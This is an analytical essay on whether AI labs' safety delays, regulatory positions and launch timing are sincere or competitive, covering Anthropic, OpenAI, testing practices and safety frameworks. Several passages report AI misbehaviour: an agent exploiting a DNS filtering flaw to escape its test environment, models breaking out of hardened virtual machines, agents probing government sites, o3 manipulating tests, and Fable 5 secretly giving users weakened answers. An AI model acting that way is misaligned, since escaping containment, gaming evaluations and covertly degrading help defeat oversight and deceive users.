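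Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and had recently left the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), made a narrower accusation in July 2026. His *6 months to live for open models* (2026) argued that Anthropic was leading a political campaign against Chinese developers, whom it accused of distilling Claude (training their own models on Claude's outputs). The company had published posts and written to legislators with policy recommendations but, in his view, very little technical evidence. Lambert thought it was in effect asking for a ban on nearly all Chinese open-weight models in the United States, which would make its own products much more secure commercially.

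Lambert didn't think Anthropic had necessarily planned this. He wrote that the campaign "may have started through a genuine business concern" and had since become regulatory capture. He also declined to blame the company's employees, saying it is easy to believe in a culture of safety when it is making you rich. On this account, a lab can engage in regulatory capture without intending to. It asks for help with a real problem, notices that some solutions also hurt its competitors, and is more easily convinced by the arguments for those solutions.

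This is more plausible than a secret strategy and needs less evidence. But gaining from a rule it asked for doesn't show that a company has captured the regulator, since a shop owner also gains when he asks the police to stop thieves. Lambert needs to show that the proposed remedy goes beyond the problem. He argued that labs should enforce their own terms, and that if Anthropic's technology is so powerful, the company ought to be able to secure its own service. The second point is weak, because a distiller can look much like any other paying customer. His stronger argument is that a ban would also hurt the American companies that build products on open models, most of which have nothing to do with distillation.

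Lambert's accusation is directly connected to release dates. He expected that within six months, by January 2027, the US government would ban or indefinitely delay open-weight models well above the level of GPT-5.5. He has an interest in the outcome because his work depends on open models.

Ball was criticizing a restriction Anthropic had placed on its own model, Fable 5. Anthropic disclosed it in the model's 319-page system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks, when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. If someone asked for help developing frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them, Fable would give a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. The original wording, which Willison reproduced, listed several methods, including altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that this would affect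 about 0.03% of traffic. Fable's restrictions on cyberattacks and biology, by contrast, were visible to users.

Ball called this "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. He said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Saying that the policy helped the critics' case is a little different from endorsing their case. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. He argued that the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic would be further ahead of everyone else.

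Anthropic apologised within two days and kept the restriction but made it visible. Flagged requests would go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user would know. In a statement that Willison quoted, the company said that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses, and that it had chosen a hidden one partly to release Fable quickly.

In the revised system card, Anthropic gave a safety reason for keeping it. The company said it feared helping other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. The same document says that using Claude to build competing models already breaks Anthropic's terms of service, and one of its headings calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards". The heading may point to a commercial motive, or it may simply describe the requests that the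 filter was meant to catch. Anthropic could easily have had both motives. Howard's objection is harder to answer, because a company worried about the overall pace of AI development has as much reason to restrict its own researchers as anyone else's.

The policy fits Salop and Scheffman's theory well in one respect, because a lab was withholding something useful from its competitors. But it is poor evidence that the tactic delays models, because the hidden version lasted about two days and competitors could use their own models instead.

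### The accusation against opponents of regulation

Companies can profit from blocking rules as well as from getting them passed. If the $50 million rule would apply to Birch, blocking it saves Birch $50 million a year. Alder's gain is less certain because it depends on small rivals closing and their customers choosing Alder.

Suppose Alder already chooses to spend $50 million a year on safety and Birch spends nothing. The rule would remove Birch's $50 million cost advantage by making both labs pay the same. Birch can accuse Alder of trying to raise a competitor's costs, and Alder can accuse Birch of profiting from neglect. Both are right about the financial effect, so if Alder's support for the rule is treated as proof of a selfish motive, Birch's opposition should be too.

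Anthropic's defenders make two versions of this charge. One is that other companies use their influence to avoid paying for safety. Anthropic was the only major AI company to openly support SB 53, and The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had tried to pressure the law's supporters with legal threats. Anthropic also opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules, according to 404 Media. The ban would have saved every lab money, including Anthropic. Opposing state laws doesn't by itself show that a lab wants to avoid safety costs, because companies may also sincerely object to fifty different sets of rules.

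The other version is that political opponents are isolating Anthropic because it supports regulation. Lee (2025) argued in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that the company's principles had brought on the attacks. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, an investor, had defended the company. The government later designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which can lose a company defence business. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* that by July 2026 the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, and that it was the only frontier lab that had declined to sign an open letter against restricting open-weight models. Jensen Huang led the letter, and his company, Nvidia, also had a commercial interest because it sells the chips that run such models.

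These events show that Anthropic had powerful opponents, but not that a competitor arranged its isolation. The company chose not to sign the letter, and officials can quarrel with a lab without encouragement from its rivals. Supporting the charge would require evidence that a competitor asked for the Pentagon's decision or helped bring it about. Even then, losing defence customers is different from having to delay a model. Anthropic was still the world's most valuable startup that July, so its isolation had evidently not ruined it, although a political dispute can delay even a very valuable company by several weeks.

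## The view that the warnings are sincere

Labs that warn about AI may be sincere. On this view, they support regulation because they believe their own warnings, and they hold models back when their test results worry them. A rival's criticism would then affect a release date only if the rival had noticed a danger the lab had missed. The evidence is that some of the labs' leaders gave the same warnings before they had a business to protect, and that the labs have since accepted delays that cost them sales.

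### Warnings from before there was a market

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that he began working on the risks of AI in 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic. He then led research at OpenAI. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, describes him there as unusually cautious. Before OpenAI had started training GPT-3, his safety team worried that the model might match general human intelligence, which delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by several months. He also wanted colleagues to check research for dangerous information before publishing it, when OpenAI was encouraging them to share their work.

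The Microsoft episode is better evidence of sincerity than any essay, because the caution hurt his own employer and he had no competing company that could gain from it. His team was mistaken, since GPT-3 came nowhere near human intelligence. That mistake makes it less likely that the caution was a calculated strategy, but it also gives critics a reason to discount his later warnings.

The same article reports that Amodei has long feared that Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI. Someone who sincerely thinks a competitor is dangerous has a reason to slow it down. So even if Amodei believes his warnings, Anthropic could still be acting against its rivals.

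A lab that sincerely believes its own warnings also has to explain why it builds the technology at all. A commenter called RogerDearnaley offered an explanation on the forum LessWrong, below a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if they develop it quickly, but only 60% if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome. The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the assumption that others would do worse, and most labs probably trust themselves more than their competitors. Two labs that reason this way will race each other even if both are sincere.

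### The delays of 2026

Amodei's beliefs in 2016 are weak evidence of the sincerity of a company that now has shareholders and thousands of customers. Decisions that require sacrifice are better evidence, and Anthropic and OpenAI made several in 2026.

| Measure | Date and length | Stated reason | What it held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations | April to June, about two months | The model's hacking ability called for stronger safeguards | General release |
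| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Announced 18 August, two weeks | Possible misalignment in models with strong hacking skills | Part of training |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October, 11 days | An AI agent had got round limits on its internet access | Training and testing |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining its next model | November to January, at least six weeks | Better security and alignment | Start of training |
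| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November, no end date | Its misuse filters were not good enough | General release |
| Anthropic waits before using new frontier models for capabilities research | Announced 30 November, 14 days per model | A first step towards a limit on AI that improves itself | Internal use |

Only two of these measures directly held up a general release, and both were Anthropic's.

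Amodei puts the Mythos delay at four months. He told a critic in October that Anthropic had had models of this class since February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it shared them only with a few organisations doing defensive security work. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote, as Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*. The four months overstate the delay, because any lab needs some time between having a model and selling it. The delay was probably still expensive, because Anthropic was ahead and gave up some of the lucrative early months that Ball described. Its lead also made waiting safer, since customers who couldn't buy Mythos had, at least at first, nothing equally good to switch to.

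OpenAI seems to have given up less by pausing in August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reports that the company said on 7 August it was slowing work on its Astra model because it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. The two-week pause began on 18 August. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September, so any delay the pause caused to the launch was short.

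The September pause began with an accident. An agent that OpenAI was testing on a search task found a weakness in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot outside its test environment. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, 吕 reported. ChatGPT and the service for software developers kept running, so OpenAI lost no immediate sales. But it said it would abandon the training run involved and start a new one, and the expense of doing so suggests the pause was not just for show.

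The danger was evidently real. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new offline training environments, which the company had tested by having its strongest models attack them. The models found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines and discovered new routes to the internet. The company's motives are less clear. The training pause was OpenAI's second in three months, and it came after agents had probed government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. A company in that position has legal and political reasons to stop, even if nobody there fears a catastrophe. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra a week later probably cost OpenAI more than the pause did, because it had planned to sell the model in October.

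Anthropic says its November measures did not follow an accident. Amodei said the company had decided to require more security for the model's weights (the trained parameters a thief would want) and better alignment, meaning behaviour that matches human intentions and values. Some reports conflated the measures. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week delay to a public release. In Amodei's essay, the six weeks apply to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. A model at that stage is normally months from launch, and its developers may make up some of the lost time.

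In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates the training delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, the wait would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

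These estimates don't measure lost sales. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and the typical frontier model on OpenRouter lost half its share of revenue in twelve weeks. A six-week delay could therefore cost Anthropic a lot of money and still do very little to postpone dangerous AI. The money matters more for judging sincerity, because the company knowingly risked it.

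The pause in general releases should have the most direct effect on sales. Amodei wrote that it had pushed back some launches, but he didn't say which models or by how long, so outsiders can't estimate the lost sales. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had also transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These moves are stronger evidence of sincerity than a postponed start date, because those people would otherwise have been working on the next product.

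### Restraint that pays

Sceptics answer that a delay can be good for business. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, written during OpenAI's August pause, Siegler (2026) said cynics would claim that the labs wanted to stop others from following them, curb their own spending before going public, or hide a shortage of computing power. Siegler also thought the labs might simply be frightened by what they were seeing.

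Some evidence suggests that OpenAI was short of computing capacity. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra was straining its capacity, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Nine days after that report, OpenAI paused its most demanding training. If it could quickly switch the idle chips to serving customers, it may have lost very little by pausing. Nobody has shown that it switched them, and the shortage doesn't explain why it threw away a training run.

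A LessWrong commenter called Archimedes raised a similar doubt about Anthropic, suggesting that the company might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that if the pause were a sham, an employee would expose it. That is a good answer to the suggestion that Amodei lied, but it is less helpful if he truthfully announced a pause that happened to suit the schedule, because an employee would then have nothing to expose.

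When a lab says its model is too good at hacking for general release, it also tells customers that the model is very good, so holding a model back can help advertise it. Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, thought the handling of Mythos was somewhere between "the greatest marketing hype ever" and proper caution. People in the industry had told him that the model was useful but "not magical".

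The November announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors apparently didn't expect the delay to cost much, or thought it was worth the cost. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and rumours that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption were circulating at the same time.

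More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the debut, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. If criticism contributed to the delay, at least some of it came from campaigners and former employees who had no competing model to sell.

Amodei himself thinks responsible behaviour brings commercial rewards, and he calls his strategy the "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. He adds that customers sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, Anthropic recovers part of what it loses by being cautious, and a delay is a smaller sacrifice than it appears.

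Some of Anthropic's own backers seem to think its warnings are poor marketing, which counts against the theory that the warnings are a sales technique. Z Finance reported that at a private meeting early in 2026, a director proposed a publicity campaign about the benefits of AI, such as discovering drugs. Amodei refused on the spot, saying that this was more a matter of human survival. One investor described him as more like a religious leader than a chief executive. Anthropic did later use its gloomy outlook in a television advertisement, shown during the World Cup, which opened with images that included a row of gravestones.

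### Bootleggers and Baptists

Both sides tend to assume that a lab's motive must be either moral or commercial. The economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked for US regulators, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why a regulation often has supporters with each motive. His example was the laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays in parts of the United States. Baptists supported them because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups didn't need to meet, and the Baptists gave politicians a reason they could repeat in public.

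In Yandle's example, the Baptists could have sincerely supported the law even though bootleggers profited from it, but their sincerity doesn't show that the law reduced drinking. Similarly, Anthropic could profit from a safety rule that its researchers want because they are afraid. A lab differs from Yandle's example because both motives may exist within one organization, or even in one person, who might not know which was stronger.

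Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers would disagree about details, such as whether the police should arrest bootleggers. The 1977 amendments to the US Clean Air Act led to a similar but more expensive disagreement. Power stations could cut their sulphur emissions by burning cleaner coal from the western states. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the east and some environmental groups favoured rules that in effect made new coal-fired stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, whichever coal they burned. This protected the eastern mines, but a limit on emissions would have been enough to keep the air clean. The parts of a rule that its stated purpose doesn't require are therefore the place to look for a commercial motive.

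### What would tell the motives apart

A sponsor's support for a rule is more convincing if the rule would burden the sponsor most. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed would be hardest on labs that, like Anthropic, rely heavily on their own models for research. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, whose criticism Amodei was answering in October, pointed out that Claude already "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that obeying a federal AI law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would ask for the opposite. But Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days, and a draft bill it had shared with Congress that autumn would have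 overridden significant parts of state law.

A lab would also be much harder to accuse of marketing if it delayed its own model while it was behind. A leader that waits uses up part of its lead, but a lab in second place may lose customers it can't easily win back. The Mythos delay isn't an example, since by Amodei's own account Anthropic was several months ahead. Nor is a call for every lab to slow down, because a lab that is behind gains if the leader stops. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's list, which includes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better. Still, a lab that refused to wait while behind wouldn't prove itself a hypocrite, because anyone who believes that comment has a sincere reason not to wait.

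A lab also gives evidence of sincerity when it keeps a position that no longer benefits it. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed, at a time when regulation was unpopular and supporting it was politically dangerous. After a broad voter backlash against AI in the November 2026 midterm elections, his latest proposals carried less political risk, so they are weaker evidence of conviction. There is also evidence against sincerity, since Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause that February, when keeping it threatened to become expensive.

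The postponed training run could provide a better test. Amodei has said that Anthropic will delay it further if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If a competitor has launched a stronger model by then and Anthropic still waits, it will be hard to explain the delay as publicity. If training starts on time, outsiders will learn much less, because the new safeguards may simply be ready.

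## Do labs time launches and cut testing in response to rivals?

When a lab launches a model, its rivals know within minutes, and their customers can often try it the same day. If rivals change one another's release dates, the effect should be easiest to find around these launches. A lab might respond to a rival's launch by announcing a finished model a few hours early, releasing one weeks early, or spending less time on tests. Moving an announcement by a few hours does the public no harm, but cutting tests might, and outsiders can rarely see it happen.

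### Launch dates and chance

The best data come from the OpenRouter records that Zhang and colleagues used to measure how quickly models lose customers. They counted 30 new frontier versions released between February 2024 and May 2026, eight of them Anthropic's. They classed a version as frontier if it ranked in the top tenth for capability when it appeared. Anthropic's median frontier release came one week after a rival's, and the researchers took this as a sign that Anthropic, the market leader, was responding to its competitors.

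A week sounds short, but labs release models so often that some launches will closely follow others by accident. Suppose that rivals' launches arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a day. The chance that at least one of them came in the last t days is:

1 − e^(−λt)

If rivals release models at random at an average rate of λ, the median time since the last rival release is 0.693/λ. Anthropic's rivals made 22 of the 30 releases. If all 22 had fallen in a single year, the median would be 11.5 days and 34% of Anthropic's releases would come within seven days of a rival's by chance, so a median of one week would be unremarkable.

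The sample covers 116 weeks, so rivals' releases were less than half as frequent as first assumed. At that lower rate, the median wait rises to about 26 days, and the chance that a release falls within seven days of a rival's drops to 17%. A median of one week across eight releases requires at least four of them to have come within a week of a rival's. If the dates were random, that would happen only about 3% of the time, which looks like fairly good evidence that labs react to rivals' releases.

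The result depends on how the releases are counted. The records are weekly, so a gap of "one week" between two launches could be anywhere from one to 13 days. If Anthropic's release counts whenever a rival launched in the same calendar week or the one before, each release has a 32% chance of counting, rather than 17%. Zhang and colleagues also count 62 frontier versions elsewhere in the paper and don't explain the difference. If 62 is the better count and rivals made the same proportion of them, rivals made about 45.

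| Rival releases | Median wait since the last one | Chance that one Anthropic release falls within a week | Chance that at least four of eight do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 in 365 days | 11.5 days | 34% | 28% |
| 22 in 116 weeks | 26 days | 17% | 3% |
| 22 in 116 weeks, using calendar weeks | 26 days | 32% | 22% |
| 45 in 116 weeks | 12.5 days | 32% | 24% |

With 45 releases and calendar weeks, the last figure is 72%. The launch dates are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic reacts to its rivals. They don't rule it out, because eight releases are enough to reveal only a very strong habit. If Anthropic launched some of the eight together, it made even fewer separate decisions.

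The calculation also assumes that labs choose launch dates independently unless they are reacting to each other. But labs avoid the same holidays and get new generations of chips at around the same time, so their launches would cluster even if no lab paid any attention to the others. A better test would compare how often rivals launched in the week before and the week after Anthropic's own launches. If Anthropic was reacting, rivals' launches should be more common than usual only in the week before, whereas shared holidays and chip schedules should make them more common in both weeks.

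Short gaps between rivals' launches also get more press coverage than long ones. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) noted that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 "just one week" after Anthropic's latest model. No lab can train and test a frontier model in a week, so if OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic, it can only have been choosing when to release a model that it had nearly finished.

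### Launches on the same day

Some launches are so close together that coincidence seems unlikely. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. Google had announced the date well in advance, so OpenAI could easily have timed its launch to draw some attention away from the conference.

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released its programming model GPT-5.3 Codex within an hour of each other. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, both companies had planned to launch at the same time, and Anthropic then moved its launch 15 minutes earlier.

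The shared day could still be a coincidence. If two labs each make ten announcements a year, spread at random over 250 working days, they will share a day about 0.4 times a year (10 × 10 / 250), or once every two and a half years. Four such labs form six pairs, so some pair will share a day more than twice a year. A shared hour adds little evidence of deliberate timing if all the labs usually announce in the morning, California time.

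The 15-minute change is harder to explain as an accident. Moving a launch by so little makes sense if a company knows when its competitor will launch and wants to be first. It could learn this without spying, because labs brief reporters before a launch and reporters talk to more than one company. Anthropic may also have had a more ordinary reason.

Even if the lab did want to beat OpenAI, a 15-minute lead is too short to have come from skipping a safety test. The commercial gain was probably small too, because customers take time to adopt a new model. Zhang and colleagues studied 277 applications that buy models through OpenRouter. A new frontier model typically took a week to become one of an application's ten most-used models, and its share of the application's use peaked after about four weeks. Launching 15 minutes before a rival might attract press coverage, but it is poor evidence that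 competition makes labs release models before they are ready.

### "Code red" and GPT-5.2

The release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 is a more serious case, because its date reportedly changed by weeks. Google had released Gemini 3 on 18 November, and it outscored OpenAI's models in important test categories. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. He wanted to put more people and computing power into improving ChatGPT, and he postponed other projects, including advertising plans, according to Fortune (2025).

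Press reports said that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but had moved it up to 9 December because of competition. On 8 December, *Google raises AI stakes as OpenAI struggles to stay on top* (Wrede, 2025) cited reports that OpenAI would launch the model that week to counter Google's progress. The model came out on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

OpenAI denied that competition from Google had determined the release date. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said OpenAI had been building the model for many months and some customers had already been testing it for several weeks. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, pointed out that OpenAI must therefore have finished the model before Altman's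 memo.

This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't build GPT-5.2 in a panic, but not that it kept to its planned launch date. A company can finish a model in November, plan to launch it in late December, and then decide to launch sooner. Simo also denied that OpenAI had moved the date, but she had an obvious reason to, because admitting to hurrying would make the company look frightened and careless.

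The unnamed sources behind the press reports gave the launch date to within two days, which makes it more likely that they were also right about the original plan. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* reports that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model. If so, people inside the company disagreed about the date, and those who wanted to launch sooner won.

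OpenAI's chief executive certainly responded to Google. OpenAI probably brought the launch forward too, although the evidence comes from unnamed sources and the company denied it. If the original plan was to launch some time before the end of December, the date moved by at most 20 days. Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI cut safety tests to launch earlier. The employees reportedly wanted to make the model better, which isn't the same as making it safer, and Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety procedures.

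Google's launch also led OpenAI to delay its advertising business and several other projects, because it moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT. A rival's launch can therefore speed up one release and delay another at the same company.

### Whether a rival's launch costs a lab its users

Altman's alarm makes sense if Google's launch was taking users from ChatGPT. In *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues argue that launches mostly don't take users from rivals. They compared app-store data on seven AI assistants for the 30 days before and after each of 15 major launches between May 2023 and December 2025.

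Total daily users grew after every launch, by 13.7% on average. ChatGPT gained users when Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude gained users when OpenAI launched o3. Total revenue also rose after every launch, by 12% on average, although downloads rose after only half of them. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the idea of an "AI war", in which one company's gain is another's loss, appears to be wrong. If they are right, a lab has much less reason to rush out a model in response to a rival's launch.

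The market roughly tripled during the study, however, so the researchers would have found growth after almost any date they picked. The 13.7% figure is well above the roughly 4% a month that steady growth would have produced, but growth was uneven. In the first three months of 2025, ChatGPT alone gained an average of 1.2 million daily users each day. The study also counted some of the same growth more than once when several labs launched models within a few weeks. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say they can't show that launches caused the growth. A comparison with 30-day periods without launches would help test whether they did.

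A lab can also lose market share while gaining users. ChatGPT's share of daily users fell from 89% to about 79% while its number of users rose from 122 million to 392 million. At its original share of the larger market, it would have had about 50 million more. Google's three launches in the study, including Gemini 3, together raised its share by nearly three percentage points. An OpenAI executive looking at the same figures as Cohen and colleagues could reasonably be worried.

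The study also covers only mobile apps, so it leaves out business contracts, which are a large part of Anthropic's revenue, and developers who pay to build products on a model. On OpenRouter, rivals' newer models do take most of the share that an older model loses.

Even there, the effect of any single launch is hard to find. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's share of revenue fell by about 23% in the four weeks after a rival released a comparable model, and by about 21% in the few four-week periods without such a release. The periods without a release mostly involved weaker models, so the comparison is rough. But a model's losses were also no greater when the new competitor was more capable. Comparable models arrived more than once every two weeks, and their effects overlapped.

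A lab that stopped releasing models would therefore lose its customers quickly, but a lab that delayed its response to a particular launch by two weeks would probably lose very few. This supports the view that competition explains why labs release models so often, but it is a much weaker reason to expect a lab to rush a launch by a week or two to answer a rival.

Managers may still rush a release because they believe a rival's launch threatens their company, even if they are wrong. They see their own figures before anyone else does, and OpenAI's reportedly showed ChatGPT traffic falling at the time of the code red. They also answer to investors and journalists, who notice which company currently has the best model.

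### Shorter safety tests

Testing is one of the last things a lab does before a release, so a lab that wants to launch sooner may shorten it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but had days for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The newspaper had spoken to eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025).

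The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the sources blamed competition, saying OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one person who was testing a model at the time called the approach "reckless" and said this was the time for more caution.

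They also complained about what the tests covered. OpenAI had promised to check how dangerous its models could become if someone trained them further, for example on material about biological weapons. This testing is slow and requires special data and outside experts. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done it only for older and less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

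Another complaint was that testers often worked on a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training had finished. If the model changes afterwards, the results may no longer apply to the public version. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called this bad practice.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no common standard required the extra training, and that the company followed best practice and published its methods.

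The point about automation is reasonable. If a computer can do overnight what used to take a team several weeks, a shorter test needn't be worse. Testing a checkpoint also saves time without reducing the amount of testing, because testers can start while engineers are still training the model. The six months of testing for GPT-4 is only one example, from a time when OpenAI released big new models much less often.

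But automated tests look for problems that somebody has already thought of. The evaluator METR gave the critics some support when OpenAI released o3. METR said it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that it expected o3 to do better if testers put more effort into drawing out its abilities (TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). A short test could therefore make a model look less capable than it was. METR's account is better evidence than that of the Financial Times's sources because METR put its name to the complaint and had no obvious reason to annoy a lab that gave it access. Even in the time it had, METR caught o3 manipulating tests in its own favour.

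METR could describe only its own experience, and the same may be true of the eight sources. A former employee told the newsletter Obsolete that information about safety procedures inside OpenAI was "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised and whether it had done it. A tester who had three days might therefore not know about another team's month of work, and employees who believed the process was thorough may not have seen enough of it to judge.

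Testers of o3 probably had much less time than testers of GPT-4. It is less clear that a rival was responsible. The sources named three competitors but no particular launch that OpenAI was trying to beat. They described steady pressure to release models more often, which would have existed regardless of exactly when Google or Meta released its next model.

OpenAI describes the change in similar terms, without mentioning pressure. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company had built a growing set of automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases, alongside longer examinations by experts. Some such change was unavoidable, because a lab that releases GPT-5.2 less than a month after GPT-5.1 can't spend six months testing each model unless it tests several at once.

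Shorter tests would be easier to defend if each new model were only slightly different from the last, since testers could rely on earlier results. But a small change in version number can accompany a large change in ability. On OpenAI's own test of professional work, GPT-5 matched or beat human experts 38.8% of the time in August 2025, and GPT-5.2 did so 70.9% of the time four months later. A model can improve that much at office work without becoming more dangerous, but someone has to test whether it has.

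OpenAI could still stop a launch after speeding up its testing. In September 2026, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor test results.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published the version of its safety framework that introduced the clause about rivals' high-risk releases. The clause sets four conditions, which *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes in full:

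- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

The clause rests on the argument that safeguards on one model achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help from another. If a competitor's model will explain how to attack a power grid, a lab's refusal to explain it stops only people who don't know about the other model. The argument has some merit, but a second unprotected model still makes dangerous help easier to find, particularly if it has hundreds of millions more users.

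The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as a rival's behaviour gets worse, which is when the condition matters most. OpenAI's own safeguards then make less difference, so it is easier to argue that weakening them is harmless.

Suppose that Alder, one of the invented labs, has filters that stop 99% of dangerous requests, and Birch releases an equally powerful model whose filters stop only 80%. Under a clause like OpenAI's, Alder could lower its standard to 81% and still be more protective than Birch. Alder might decide not to, or conclude that this would add too much risk, but the requirement to stay more protective than Birch would not prevent it. If Birch had a similar clause and a third lab then launched with filters that stopped 60%, both Alder and Birch could lower their standards to just above 60%.

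That would change what a model refuses to do and might also change its release date. Building filters takes time, so a lab that needs to stop only 81% of dangerous requests could launch earlier than one that needs to stop 99%.

The framework's wording may change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, the company was preparing another version, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

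Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause in February 2026, and some measures in its July 2026 policy depend on other developers taking them too. Anthropic can therefore forgo those measures if its competitors simply don't adopt them, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after a competitor releases something dangerous.

Both policies let competition affect safety, but a company may not use all the freedom its policy allows. Anthropic postponed its next training run in November 2026 without waiting for other labs to do the same. If OpenAI used its clause as written, it would have to announce the adjustment. That announcement would be much better evidence that competition had weakened a model's safeguards than any number of launches a week apart.

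## Did a rival's warning take a model off the market?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline, three days after its release and one day after Amazon reported a fault in it. Amazon builds competing models, but it is also one of Anthropic's largest investors. A lab's managers can decide how to respond to a competitor's launch, but a warning to the government can reach officials with the power to withdraw a model against the lab's wishes.

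### Three days on sale

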